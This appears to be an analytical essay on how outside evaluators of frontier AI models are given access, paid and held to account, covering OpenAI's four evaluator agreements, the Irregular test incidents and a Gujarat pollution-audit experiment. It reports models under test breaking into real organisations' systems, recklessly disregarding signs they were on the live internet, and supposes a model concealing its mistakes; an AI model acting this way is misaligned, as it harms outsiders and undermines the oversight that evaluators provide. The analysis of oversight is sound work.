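METR's agreement gives the evaluator the clearest control over the investigation. METR decides what to investigate within the selected training run and how, and it can change course as results come in. But OpenAI selected the run, and acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted to survey misaligned behaviour broadly and had asked to analyse incidents inside the company. If the worst behaviour occurred in another training run, investigating this one won't reveal it.

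Goodfire's agreement hardly resembles an assessment. OpenAI states that its own researchers are the main audience for the results and will use them to improve safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the work is supplementation, which the developer can properly direct. It may well make OpenAI's models safer. But OpenAI announced it alongside three agreements meant to check the company, which could lead readers to count four independent assessors when there are probably only three.

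Mowshowitz cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has invested in Goodfire. The open letter's conditions wouldn't disqualify an evaluator over a possible purchase that never happened, but an evaluator whose software a developer uses in its training runs could easily develop other significant business with that developer.

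METR and Transluce have a stronger claim to meet the letter's conditions, since neither takes payment from OpenAI for this work. Bak-Coleman (2026) thinks those conditions are too weak. His paper, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the people and donors behind the twelve member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum. He finds that wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities fund many of the evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, a METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, had also been a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity funded with oil money paid the inspectors.

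His evidence shows connections, but not that any of them changed a finding. He also says that he relied heavily on AI to prepare the charts, and he invites corrections. His argument does not depend on proof of influence, because he applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Some would. The letter's conditions cover ownership, commercial business and payment for results, but a nonprofit could satisfy all of them and still depend on a donor whose fortune is in AI shares. This tie is weaker than Accenture's because the donor does not choose the evaluator for each job, but it would be easy to disclose.

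### What the evaluators can publish

The terms for Apollo and Transluce improve on the older OpenAI contracts, whose published wording did not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing publication. Apollo can now publish its own conclusions, its methods and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

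It will sometimes be hard to tell whether OpenAI has kept to this rule. An unfavourable finding about an unreleased model almost always contains confidential information, so OpenAI can usually give a permitted reason for removing it. The same difficulty arises earlier, when Apollo asks for material, because Apollo will find it hard to judge why OpenAI withheld a document that Apollo has never seen. OpenAI may withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material looks bad.

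Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how Transluce can contest decisions about access or redactions. It first raises a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will receive the full findings without redactions, which matters for enforcement because a body other than the team under assessment can then compare them with the public report and ask why a passage was removed. The committee is still part of OpenAI's own governance, and Transluce describes no appeal to anyone outside it.

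Transluce's pilot gives its staff access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement bars them from publishing results about such models. Internal use is one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company. The committee can't make up for this restriction for the public. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in an internal model, OpenAI and its committee would know, but everyone else would have to wait until the company released the model or changed the terms.

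Transluce will, however, report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will also record its working conditions according to AEF-1. The list of refused requests may be the most useful part of the report for anyone judging the arrangement, because a developer faces no consequences for refusals that stay secret.

Each embedded Transluce employee needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible for people with access to its training systems, and evaluators have conflicts of interest too. But the same screening could keep out a persistent critic, and a conflict of interest is easy to allege in a field this small.

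### What employees can tell an evaluator

Embedded evaluators can learn things in conversation that no document records. Under its agreement, Apollo may publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team noticed a model concealing its mistakes and kept training it to meet a deadline. Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the account is true, and can publish the account if OpenAI provides one. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for its own proof in the training records. It might find the model's concealment there, since it has access to reasoning traces, but it would be less likely to find out why the team continued unless somebody had written that down. Without proof, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain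 how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

There is a reasonable case for requiring evaluators to confirm an employee's remark with a second source before publishing it as a finding. Employees misremember, repeat rumours, and know only their part of a large organisation, and publishing a mistaken remark would harm both the company and the evaluator's reputation. Journalism has similar rules, but here one of the two acceptable sources is the company that the remark may embarrass. The rule works well for technical facts, which can usually be checked against data, but badly for motives, pressure and ignored warnings.

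The evaluator's right to report a refusal gives the company some reason to cooperate, because readers who learn that OpenAI declined to attest to something will suspect a problem. But they can't tell whether the missing statement was an error, a trade secret or a serious failure. If Apollo reports several refusals, it may be hard to know whether OpenAI is hiding a great deal or its staff simply gossip.

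OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may speak with, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone not on the list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who isn't on the list therefore can't take a serious complaint to Apollo confidentially. Even an approved employee takes some risk, because a request for an attestation reveals to OpenAI what the evaluator has heard, and the company may guess who said it from the short list of people who could have.

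Employees had a recent reason to worry about this. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, but OpenAI gave a contrary account. Mowshowitz describes the ostensible reason as inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

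The two accounts may partly describe the same events. A researcher who gave an evaluator something that OpenAI had not cleared would have broken a confidentiality rule and also helped an investigation. Outsiders know too little about what was shared, with whom, and how clear the rule was to judge whether a dismissal was fair. But even if OpenAI was right about all three, the dismissals could discourage other employees from answering evaluators' questions. Those employees will remember that three colleagues lost their jobs over this kind of collaboration, and are unlikely to know exactly what the three did wrong.

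One of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access to safety information. He asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. According to Mowshowitz, all three regard the November agreements as a retreat from that promise and think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. OpenAI had just dismissed them, so they are not neutral witnesses, but they know what its researchers can see and therefore what an outsider would be missing.

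### How far the access falls short of an employee's

Transluce, which has reason to present its own agreement favourably, still writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In a report by the American broadcaster NPR, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that the evaluators have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None can read the internal Slack messages in which staff discuss their work. An evaluator who could read them might learn of problems that staff hadn't thought to mention or hadn't wanted to disclose.

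Mowshowitz raises a probably more important objection, that no evaluator under the four agreements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers this the main function of an embedded evaluator, and Anthropic named this task in its September announcement. At OpenAI, Apollo examines claims about models, METR a training run, Transluce a set of tests, and Goodfire the inside of models during training. All four could do their jobs perfectly without discovering that OpenAI had broken its own rules by releasing a model.

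"Employee-like" access can have limits, since no ordinary employee has access to everything. In October, METR offered a more precise standard, under which an evaluator should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. By this standard, OpenAI can refuse to show an evaluator its sales forecasts or the plans for its next data centre. It can't as easily justify limiting the evaluator to a list of approved colleagues, because an employee studying deception in a model would ask whoever had trained it.

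OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company is opening some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, the ones that matter most for assessing the relevant safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, intermediate versions of models, training data and monitoring systems. That is far more than the evaluators of GPT-5.5 or gpt-oss appear to have had. OpenAI also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not yet on the list, and that there is a process for getting statements about things they have learned informally.

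OpenAI's broader defence is that these are pilots. It calls them a first phase, points out that nobody has standardised embedded assessments, and expects to deepen the relationships over time. Security is a real reason to begin cautiously. OpenAI may also have a legal reason that it has not given. The week of the announcement, California sued the company over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and any evaluator's report could become evidence.

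Apollo agrees that its pilot is a first step towards broader access and disclosure. Nathan Calvin, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers the four collaborations reasonable if better ones follow. Anthropic has promised wider access, but nobody can yet compare how the two companies' arrangements work in practice, because Anthropic was still working out the details of its own in September. OpenAI and its evaluators have since published some of theirs.

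OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and its plans with Transluce offer an early test of that description. The two organisations intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models, deeper access to the tests, and information on how OpenAI uses the results when it decides whether to release a model. That information would bring an evaluator close to the company's own decisions for the first time under these agreements. The organisations have agreed that they intend to hold the assessment but have not finalised the details, and Transluce has no right to return.

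## Which rules does a paying developer have reason to enforce?

Some of an evaluator's duties protect the developer, and others protect the people who read the report. Conduct rules, which cover how an evaluator works, require the evaluator to keep the developer's secrets, secure its own computers, and test only the systems it has permission to test. If it leaks an unreleased model's answers, the developer suffers and has an obvious reason to enforce the rules.

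Rules on rigour and independence make a report trustworthy to outsiders. They require enough time, sound methods, honest reporting and disclosure of interests. A developer with a favourable report to publish has little reason to complain if the evaluator broke one.

Writing a duty of honest reporting into the contract does not give the developer a reason to enforce it. The parties can change a contract by agreement, and either can overlook a breach by the other. If a term requires the evaluator to state how many days it had for the evaluation, and the developer doesn't want that disclosed, they can agree to leave it out and neither will sue. An official or customer who relied on the report usually can't enforce the term, because in most legal systems only the parties can sue on a contract, with some exceptions for contracts meant to benefit somebody else. Most of these contracts are also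 secret, so a reader of the report would seldom know that the term existed.

### The security terms OpenAI sets for suppliers

The supplier terms that OpenAI publishes show how thorough a developer can be when a breach would hurt it. Its *Professional services security measures* (2026) applies to firms that provide professional services to OpenAI or on its behalf. It does not mention evaluators of AI models, whose agreements may contain different terms. But the more general *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) covers anyone who supplies goods, services or software, so a paid evaluator probably has similar security duties.

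Under the 2026 terms, a supplier must send OpenAI a list of its staff at least 15 days before the work begins and report any change within 24 hours. It must verify each person's identity and, where the law permits, search criminal records for everywhere the person has lived or worked in the previous seven years. Only people on the list may have access. The supplier must keep security logs for at least a year and hand over the relevant ones on request. It may not let another firm see confidential data without OpenAI's written approval. Under OpenAI's separate data terms, when an agreement ends, the supplier must delete, destroy or return OpenAI's data, as OpenAI chooses, and certify that it has done so.

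A supplier must tell OpenAI about a security incident within 24 hours of discovering it and repay the reasonable costs of fixing the damage, up to any liability limit in the agreement. OpenAI or an auditor it appoints can inspect documents and premises during the contract and for a year afterwards. A supplier that discovers a gap in its own compliance must report it without delay and submit a repair plan for approval. On paper, OpenAI has a written rule, several ways to detect a breach and a financial sanction. It also has a strong motive to enforce the rule because the secrets at stake are its own.

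OpenAI can also grant written exceptions that allow a supplier's staff to work for another AI laboratory at the same time, use devices the supplier doesn't manage, or take longer than 15 days to repair a critical vulnerability. This is reasonable, since OpenAI bears most of the risk. A developer could waive a duty of honest reporting just as easily, but other people would then bear the risk.

Some of these terms could even harm outsiders' interests if they applied to an evaluator. The restriction on working for another laboratory protects OpenAI's secrets, but it also limits individual staff to one client. A small evaluator without enough people for separate teams would depend more on that client.

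The clause on incidents is more troubling. A supplier must not tell a regulator or any other third party about a security incident unless OpenAI directs it to or the law requires it, and OpenAI controls the timing and content of the notice. The definition of an incident covers OpenAI's and its customers' data and systems, and the systems a supplier uses for the work. It is unclear whether this would include a test in which OpenAI's model breaks into a stranger's computers. If so, the supplier could not warn the stranger unless OpenAI directed it to or the law required it. Otherwise, the supplier would not be bound by the 24-hour deadline for telling OpenAI.

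The possibility that a model might attack outsiders while under test seems to have received little attention when these controls were developed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to list seven security risks of giving evaluators access, including model theft, stolen passwords and accidental exposure. It assigns the controls against these risks to developers, evaluators or both, but has no separate category for attacks on outsiders by a model under test. Google supported the project, and the participants included the chief technology officer of Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills. By the time the paper appeared in May 2026, models under test in environments built by Irregular had entered real organisations' systems, apparently without anyone noticing.

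### Tests that reached real companies

Irregular is a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that it raised $80 million from investors in 2025 and has claimed annual revenue in the millions. Its tests include capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find hidden information on a simulated network. The network should have been sealed off from the internet, but an error in the set-up left it open, and models from four developers entered the systems of real organisations.

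The discovery began with a separate case, the Hugging Face break-in. Two days after OpenAI announced the break-in, Anthropic started searching the records of its own cyber evaluations. It found three incidents by the following day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular informed OpenAI two days later, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August. Meta also learned of its incident from Irregular. Google confirmed its own only on 18 September, after a newspaper had reported it. Irregular said it had told the developers concerned in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

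| Developer | Known incidents | Who set up the test | How the developer learned of it | Its public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four, the earliest in January 2026 | Irregular built the environment; Anthropic supplied the model's instructions | Its own search of test records | A misunderstanding between the two companies |
| OpenAI | One website | Irregular ran the test | From Irregular | A misconfigured test environment |
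| Meta | One outside service | Irregular, apparently with some involvement by Meta | From Irregular | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" |
| Google | Three companies, in May 2026 | Irregular ran the test | From Irregular, by Irregular's account | Unintended internet access; the model stopped each time |

Meta was the only one of the four to name Irregular and blame it for the whole error. Its spokesman called Irregular "an independent testing company Meta uses". But Griffin and Metz write that Meta was working on the test environment with Irregular, which suggests the two were less separate than the spokesman implied.

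Anthropic gave the fullest account of who had done what. In its instructions, it told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and it set no limits on where the model could look. Irregular built the environment and, for one exercise, chose a fictional company whose name matched a real website's. Neither company knew that the internet was open, though either could have found out by checking the connections before the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that both could have read the records more thoroughly, and wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

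Irregular told Alexander Martin, a journalist at Recorded Future News, that the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". If so, Meta's explanation is probably incomplete, since Anthropic found failures on both sides of a very similar arrangement. Meta may have divided the work with Irregular differently, though. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta promised a full retrospective, which could settle the point.

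Irregular made few details public. Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) reports that on 7 August the firm declined to say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. It may have had no choice, because a confidentiality clause like OpenAI's would have barred it from answering. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. Google says it made sure the three companies knew, but the public did not find out until about seven weeks after Irregular notified Google.

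The division of responsibility also depends on how the models behaved. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. It later withdrew that judgement and concluded, in a fuller assessment, that its models had tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. That conclusion shifts some responsibility from whoever configured the environment to the company that trained the model. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Google did not regard its own model's behaviour as misalignment, because the model had stopped in all three cases.

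### Why nobody noticed for months

All four developers had strong reasons to prevent these break-ins, which embarrassed them and could have exposed them to legal claims. But none is known to have discovered one through routine supervision of Irregular. Anthropic looked for any only after a competitor disclosed a similar failure, and two others learned of theirs from Irregular.

Anthropic's first review missed an incident despite covering 141,006 test runs. While assembling records for METR to examine, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a further set of runs that the review had overlooked. The incident dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, including many from outside its cyber evaluations, and found no others as severe.

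In a letter of 2 September, US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs from these tests and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered his earlier question whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July. He added that nothing in its reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

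Anthropic had partly conceded this two days before the letter. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large effort in the spring to secure the company's systems and its internal use of AI agents. The effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but in general it only ran automated reviews of a sample of the records afterwards. Irregular has not published a comparable account of its monitoring. Each company may have assumed the other was watching, although neither has said so.

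The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar accident that summer and detected it much sooner. According to OpenAI, the institute deliberately gave models internet access in a test that began on 25 July, but did not explain what use was allowed. Models from OpenAI and another laboratory then acted outside the test's boundary. Security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. Live monitoring evidently helps, though those transfers may have been easier to spot than anything in Irregular's tests. The institute takes no fee from developers, so commercial payment can't be the only cause of careless containment.

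### What Anthropic now asks of outside testers

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic lists in its August post.

The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator will work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits. Before starting, the evaluator should have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close human supervision. The evaluator should also confirm that the task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted area.

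The instructions to the model must list what it may and may not do. They should give commands, such as "do not use the internet", rather than claims, such as "no internet is available". If the July instructions had been commands, they would have applied even with the connection open. During the test, a monitoring system should track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model leaves its permitted area, the system should end the test and alert a person.

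These rules are much clearer than the arrangement they replaced, and Anthropic says it follows them in its own tests. They also give the evaluator specific duties, and Anthropic can check whether it performs them. It is unclear how often Anthropic will do so. The August post announces no inspections of evaluators and no penalty for breaking the rules, though Anthropic had promised in July to do "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors. In its later assessment, Anthropic says partners must follow the rules before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. An evaluator that refuses therefore presumably loses access, but one that agrees can skip a check and keep its access unless somebody finds out.

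OpenAI also promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, decides on requests for internet access, and sets expectations for monitoring and stopping a test. It had evidently not settled all of this with its evaluators beforehand. It can be reasonable for two companies to direct a test together, but if one writes the instructions and the other builds the environment, someone has to be responsible for checking that the instructions match the environment.

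None of the four developers has publicly said that it dismissed Irregular. OpenAI and Anthropic both thanked the company and said they expected to keep working with it. Any of the four may have penalized it privately. There are also decent reasons for restraint. The developers shared some of the fault, and an evaluator that expects harsh punishment may be slower to report its mistakes. Another possible reason is that few firms do this work. Four of the largest developers had used the same one, so a threat to hire another may not have been very credible.

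### When honest reporting pays

Irregular's clients all had reason to enforce the rule that a test must stay within its boundaries, but the breach still went undiscovered for months. A softened report would be harder to detect, and the developer would have less reason to look for it. A simple model shows roughly how large the penalty would have to be to make up for the lower chance of detection.

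Suppose an evaluator discovers a serious danger in a model and can either report it fully or play it down so that the report reads as favourable. Let *V* be the value of the future work the evaluator might get from this developer, *a* the chance that the developer hires it again after a favourable report, and *b* the chance after an adverse one. Playing down the danger raises the evaluator's expected future income by (*a* − *b*) × *V*.

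It also runs a risk. Let *q* be the chance that somebody exposes the softened report, and *D* what the evaluator loses if that happens, including fines and lost business. The expected cost of playing down the danger is *q* × *D*. Honest reporting therefore pays when

*q* × *D* > (*a* − *b*) × *V*.

For example, suppose the future work is worth $2 million to the evaluator, and the chance of being rehired is 90% after a favourable report and 60% after an adverse one. Playing down the danger is then worth 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty must exceed $600,000 / 0.05, or $12 million, to deter this.

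The developer could not impose a penalty that large by ending the relationship, because the evaluator would lose at most the $2 million of future work. A $2 million penalty would deter the evaluator only if the chance of exposure exceeded 30%. The developer would also have little reason to punish the evaluator, since it benefited from the softened report.

The numbers are invented. Nobody appears to have measured them for AI evaluators, although researchers have measured how payment affects inspectors in other industries. The next table shows how the required penalty changes when one number changes and the others stay the same.

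| Case | Gain from playing down the danger | Chance of exposure | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $600,000 | 5% | $12 million |
| Exposure is more likely | $600,000 | 25% | $2.4 million |
| Future work is worth $500,000 | $150,000 | 5% | $3 million |
| Chance of rehiring after an adverse report is 85% | $100,000 | 5% | $2 million |

Making exposure more likely, or making renewal depend less on the result, reduces the penalty needed to an amount an evaluator could conceivably pay. Whatever penalties the law provides, raising one beyond what an evaluator can pay adds little deterrence, because an organisation can't lose more than it has. A $5 million penalty would already bankrupt an evaluator with $3 million in the bank, so a $12 million penalty would hardly deter it further.

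The model leaves out the cost of thorough testing. If that testing costs $100,000 more than a quick check, an evaluator that does only the quick check saves $100,000 and improves its chance of renewal. Its total gain rises to $700,000, and the required penalty rises to $14 million.

It also treats a softened report as a single deliberate choice. In practice, an evaluator can leave out a doubtful example, describe a result as preliminary, or move a warning to an appendix. Each change may be defensible and contain nothing false, which makes misconduct hard to prove. The chance of exposure may then be well below 5%. Some of this softening could also be unintentional, and a penalty will not deter people who don't know they are doing it.

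A difference in renewal rates can distort the evidence even if every evaluator is honest and nobody threatens anyone. Suppose some evaluators use sensitive tests that always find a problem, while others use weaker tests that never do. With the renewal rates in the example, about 73% of the evaluators with weak tests would still be working for the developer after three renewals, compared with about 22% of those with sensitive tests. The developer would be left mostly with evaluators who find nothing.

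### Reputation, staff and the developer's own interests

An exposed evaluator may lose much more than one client. If it had six clients, each offering future work worth $2 million, and lost all of them, the penalty would reach the $12 million in the example. A developer also gains little from a clean report that nobody believes. An evaluator with several clients therefore has good reason to protect its reputation.

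But reputation protects readers only if somebody discovers the breach and the clients who learn of it care. A lenient evaluator might lose developers that want credible reports but attract those that want an easy launch. Discovering the breach is the harder condition to meet. Irregular's failures became public because the break-ins affected other organisations and left records that a developer could search. When an evaluator removes a warning from a draft, there is no victim who can point to the removal, and the records usually belong to the evaluator and the developer.

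An evaluator's staff also have motives besides income. Many presumably chose this field because they worry about dangerous AI, and some would refuse to suppress a finding however much money they were offered. They also make exposure more likely, since anyone who objects may resign and speak publicly, if confidentiality terms allow it. In the model, unwillingness to mislead acts as an extra cost of dishonesty. If the staff would need more than $600,000 to overcome it, the evaluator in the original example would report honestly even without an outside penalty.

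How often this holds is unknown. Concern about safety can also have the opposite effect, because an evaluator that believes its access does good has a reason to protect that access. METR, which works unpaid, acknowledged this kind of pressure in its 2026 report. A charity's staff may accept milder wording in a report to keep their access next year, and sincerely believe this is the responsible choice.

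The best reason to doubt the model is that developers need accurate warnings themselves. Anthropic writes that understanding in detail what a model can do allows it to design suitable safeguards. Hurel and colleagues note that the pace and commercial pressure of development can leave even well-meaning developers with blind spots. A developer that drops evaluators for reporting bad news will eventually release a model whose dangers it doesn't understand, and may suffer serious harm as a result. A sensible developer might therefore be as willing to rehire an evaluator after an adverse report as after a favorable one. The evaluator would then gain nothing by playing down a danger, and even a small risk of a penalty would be enough to make honesty the better choice.

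The argument that developers will enforce standards themselves is most convincing for reports that only they read. A developer can want a frank private warning and a mild public summary. It then has reason to enforce sound methods and enough testing, because poor work would mislead its own staff. It has much less reason to insist that the public version disclose that the evaluator had little time, was denied access to a model, or has other business with the company. Rules on public disclosure therefore need outside enforcement more than rules on technical quality do.

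Even for technical quality, a developer can have less interest in enforcing standards than the public does, because it bears only part of the harm. In the Irregular cases, the models entered systems that belonged to strangers. A developer deciding whether to delay a launch for another week of testing will count everything it would lose from the delay, but perhaps only the part of the danger that would come back to it as lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

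These arguments suggest that the gap between *a* and *b* varies from one developer to another, and perhaps between an ordinary month and the week before a launch. Some public evidence points to a small gap, such as OpenAI's approval of a METR review that criticised it, but developers choose which cases become public. No developer appears to publish how often it rehires evaluators after adverse reports and after favourable ones. Those two rates would be the most direct evidence, though readers would also need to know why each relationship ended.

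## What happened in other industries where the inspected firm paid the inspector?

Economists have measured how inspectors in other industries behave when the inspected firm pays them. The best evidence comes from an experiment in western India that changed who chose factories' inspectors, how the inspectors were paid and who checked their work. Bond ratings show what happened when the payer changed and little else did. American companies kept paying their own auditors, but a public board began to inspect those auditors. After the PIP breast implant scandal, patients tested in court whether they could sue an inspector that had missed a fraud.

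### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered polluting plants to have outside environmental audits, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a nonprofit that supported a later experiment. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's air and water pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

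Hardly anyone checked the auditors' readings, although the written rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for an inaccurate report and void its other reports. The market price of an audit suggests that auditors did not always take the readings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in its sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of 24,000, and people in the trade said that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

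With the regulator's help, the researchers ran an experiment on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't pick a lenient one or dismiss a strict one. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these back-checks, but the visits were unannounced. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the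 least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

A 20% chance of a back-check adds up over many readings. If an auditor falsifies one reading at each of ten plants, and each reading is independently subject to that 20% chance, the probability that at least one false reading gets checked is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. One discrepancy could be an honest error, since pollution varies from day to day, but repeated readings below the back-checks are harder for an auditor to explain.

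Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this could happen. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had put 73% of the plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where only 19% belonged. They seem to have written down a safe number regardless of actual emissions, even for some plants that were much cleaner than reported, presumably because inventing a reading cost less than taking one.

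Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement was not simply due to better auditors moving to the better-paid work.

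Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit each year, and the reduction shrank from 23 points to 19 when the researchers adjusted for the kinds of plant that did file. The new system also did not end false reporting. For particles, auditors still placed 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, gives this as a fall of 28%. The fall came mostly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The estimate for air pollution was small and could easily have been chance, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.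 The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimated fall, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The regulator's own files make it fairly clear why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened the plant with closure or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. An honest audit therefore exposed a very dirty plant to a serious penalty but made little difference to a slightly dirty one. If the regulator had ignored the reports, better auditing would probably have made its files more accurate without reducing pollution.

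### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because every plant under the new system got all three. There were too few plants to create comparison groups in which only one of these changed.

Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the parts would work alone. If the regulator had only raised the fee, an auditor could have kept the extra money, or passed some of it back to the plant, and gone on inventing readings. If it had added back-checks but let plants choose their auditors, auditors would still have won work by being known as lenient. Random assignment without a fixed fee could have left auditors with too little money to take the measurements. In the incentive model from the previous section, random assignment and central payment remove most of what an auditor gains by softening a report, and back-checks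 raise the chance of being caught.

There is weaker evidence on two of the elements. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling through the previous year. The timing is consistent with the incentive causing the rise, but all auditors under the new system got it at once, so something else that changed that month could be responsible. Back-checks alone may also have improved accuracy. After the engineers visited plants that a firm audited under the old system, the firm's later reports on old-system plants became more accurate, perhaps because it realised it could be caught there too.

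The leaders of Gujarat's regulator approved all the main changes in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audit system, did not agree to them until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random and the plants have paid them a fixed price. The inspected firm is therefore paying the auditor again, but it no longer has any say in who the auditor is. By 2019, the on-site back-checks had not started, and officials were reading through the audit reports instead. None of the officials would give 3ie a reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented the checks.

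Neither 3ie nor J-PAL gives a figure for false reports under this partial version. An auditor no longer needs to please the plant to be hired again, but a plant could still offer a bribe, and an auditor could still save money by skipping the measurements. Someone who only reads the report in an office won't detect a plausible invented number.

The idea has since spread in the same incomplete form. Two other Indian states held consultations on it but changed nothing. In August 2025 the national government issued rules for environmental auditors that include random assignment. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students in Law and Other Things, points out that when an auditor's findings conflict with a government official's, the official's prevail, and that the rules do not require anyone to publish the audits.

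Duflo and colleagues warn that their results cover only two years and may not carry over to other industries or countries. Over a longer period, the engineers who did the back-checks might have begun colluding with the auditors. Still, the study was randomised, which is rare in research on inspectors, and it checked the auditors' reports against independent measurements. It is strong evidence that the same auditors will report more honestly under different rules.

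### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

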